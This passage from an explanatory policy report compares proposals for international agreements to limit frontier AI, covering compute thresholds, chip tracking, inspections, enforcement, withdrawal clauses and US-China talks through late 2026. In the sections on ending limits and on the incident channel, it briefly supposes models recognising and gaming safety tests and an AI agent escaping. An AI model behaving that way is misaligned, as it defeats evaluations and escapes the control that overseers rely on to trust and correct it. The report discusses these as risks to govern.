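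Testing fits into Plan A because outsiders would have access to the models and know how developers had made them. They could look for weaknesses in the development method instead of relying only on test scores. Plan A's authors also recommend limiting how far a company's internal models can get ahead of its public ones, which governments could do sooner. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* singles out this recommendation for praise. The limit would reduce the main gap in laws that require testing only at public release.

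### A draft agreement to stop short of superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has made a stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

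The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act and a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers could not train most of the new models that those rules would require them to test. Testing would matter less than under Plan A, and inspectors would mainly check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Assuming for illustration that each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the ban's threshold.

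The same arithmetic explains why the agreement would also restrict research. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, then after two years the 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about five months. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year, and at the upper end the limit on chips would be out of date within months.

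The United States and China would lead an executive council that other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues argue that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up, perhaps in a couple of years. The agreement would therefore provide for export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out, and for disrupting their projects as a last resort.

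### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposes something much less intrusive. He doubts that threats of sabotage can keep the peace, because neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and a standing threat to start a war over ambiguous evidence would keep both countries on edge.

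Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. People would still have to check scientific discoveries and build factories, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. The greater danger would be a growing number of separate harms, such as attacks on infrastructure, new pathogens and accidents.

The proposal has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would gather better intelligence on AI progress and accidents. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Finally, and most importantly for Mazarr, it would make its society and data centres harder to damage, so that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

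This requires less trust than a treaty with inspectors, and a government could begin most of it alone. But it would do less to slow a dangerous race, because each side would keep building. The case for it also weakens if progress is sudden, and Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden breakthrough might still act violently.

The three proposals respond differently to the gaps that testing leaves.

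| Gap | Plan A | 2025 draft agreement | Mazarr's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden models | Joint control of new chips, and audits of data centres | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | National intelligence |
| Sudden advances | Published algorithms and access to models | A ban on large training runs and limits on research | Continued investment to keep pace |
| False alarms | Each side can see the other's research and raise concerns | Confidence-building measures in the early stages | Better detection of accidents and of who caused an attack |
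| Fear of attack | Computing power that neither side could keep if the deal failed | Enforcement steps agreed in advance | Promises not to attack, and data centres that are hard to destroy |

Governments could not simply adopt all of these at once. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure to protect it, while Plan A and the draft agreement require it to be declared and concentrated. A hardened, well-defended data centre at a known address would fit both approaches, but a secret one would look like a breach to an inspector.

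### Cost and intrusion

A long halt would mean forgoing many of AI's benefits and would hurt companies and financial markets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and that the United States would give up its lead. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies a halt, but this will not persuade people who think the risk is much lower.

Gan's figures show how much this disagreement matters. If the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a race between the two countries would have a 28 percent chance of ending in disaster. Cooperation would then be worth so little that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Even if monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it only until month 5.3. Governments therefore need to agree roughly on how great the danger is, as well as on inspections. Tests could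 help them agree if they produced convincing evidence of danger.

Barnett suggests starting by keeping the option of restraint open. Tracking chips now would cost relatively little and would not commit anyone to a pause. The option would be hard to recover if chips spread to hidden sites, and almost impossible to recover once someone had released a sufficiently dangerous model.

Inspections are the second difficulty. The draft agreement would involve tracking perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers and interviewing them about their work. A government could use the same system to watch its critics. The draft's answer is that the present course could give a few people at one company control of the most powerful technology ever made, and that narrow rules and international oversight would limit abuse. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but it does little to reassure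 researchers in countries where the government already monitors its critics.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A still needs a good deal of trust. Each side would have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. The plan aims to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the total were equivalent to 20 million H100s, an invented figure, the uncovered 1 percent would be equivalent to 200,000, more than enough to train a frontier model if one country held them all.

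Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. *Additional research for Plan A* reports disagreement among its authors about covert projects and substantial remaining uncertainty. According to the unofficial summary, they still expect a covert Chinese project to fail if verification works as planned. They also argue that secret projects inside companies are already normal, so an agreement that caught only some of them would be an improvement.

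That reply is a stronger argument about safety than about stability. Catching half of all secret projects would be better than catching none, but a state that had stopped its own programme would be more exposed to the undetected half than it is today.

### Enforcement

Discovering a breach is useful only if someone responds. In Gan's model, the response is to restart the race, which is believable when a country would rather race than wait. Under the draft agreement, the response begins with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project by other means.

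Sanctions would be slow compared with a response window of a few months. The last resort looks much like the sabotage in MAIM, with the same risk of attacking over a mistake. An agreement would improve on MAIM in one respect, because both sides would have accepted the limits and the consequences of breaching them beforehand. It would help more if they also agreed who decides whether a breach has occurred. Friedman includes evidence standards and dispute bodies among the things the parties would have to trust.

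Another objection is that leaving chips intact makes a breakout too quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would instead keep existing AI services running, and they hope that strong verification, with the political will to act on it, will be enough. Barnett notes that if monitoring equipment proved untrustworthy, states could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips are off. This would be easy to check, but it would also end the AI services.

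### How a limit ends

Every limit on AI also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single country could leave.

Withdrawal clauses make governments more willing to sign a treaty, especially when their view of the risks could change quickly. They can also cause disputes. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate.

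Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving the agreement, based on how long it would take a country outside it to catch up. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. About 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer notice periods. An open exit is still less dangerous than a secret breach, because the other members can prepare and restart when the notice ends.

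A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers would spend the last months preparing to race. A condition such as "when AI is safe enough" is closer to the purpose of the agreement but invites argument over whether it has been met. Finke therefore combines the two in an agreement that would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing larger training runs.

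Tests would be an obvious but risky basis for those conditions. Companies that stood to earn billions from an early end to the limits would train their models to pass, and models' ability to recognise tests would make their good behaviour in them harder to trust. Finke considers a council of experts, though governments might reject its judgment as a limit on their sovereignty. A council that had to weigh test results alongside other evidence would be harder to game than a single score.

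Plan A expects any agreement to end eventually, and favors an orderly restart over a sudden one. It notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons broke down after thirty years. New START expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Thirty years would be more than enough for most AI proposals, but the START treaties covered weapons that changed slowly.

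### Where the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, set up a channel for incidents, and keep people involved in major military decisions. The published terms do not require either country to test a model, declare its chips or admit an inspector.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping officially agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on that agreement with an official dialogue about military AI.

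Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials told Chow that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing can presumably learn the same about the United States, which gives both sides reason to attend and to be guarded.

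During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next session due by November, and mention a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

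The channel is the most useful of these steps for testing because it gives a government a way to explain an escaped agent. Its value will depend on what counts as an incident and how soon a country must report one.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. It would be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice.

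BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety at the same meeting. "Minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a shared principle to a binding rule. Trump also spoke in Shenzhen against global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

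Ng (2026) observed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips remain a serious dispute. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

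In Gan's model, such restrictions can make a pause easier to sustain. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. The model leaves out the resentment that the restrictions cause and the smuggling they encourage, and smuggling makes chips harder to count. China would also be unlikely to accept a pause that preserved its disadvantage while the United States kept tightening the restrictions.

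More modest cooperation may be realistic. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a pragmatic approach. Two domestic testing laws that were passed separately but covered some of the same dangers would seem to fit. The Center for American Progress argues that slowing frontier development requires mutual self-interest, not trust, but that important groups may not take the idea seriously until at least one of the governments does.

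Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs are the main issue left over from Shenzhen.
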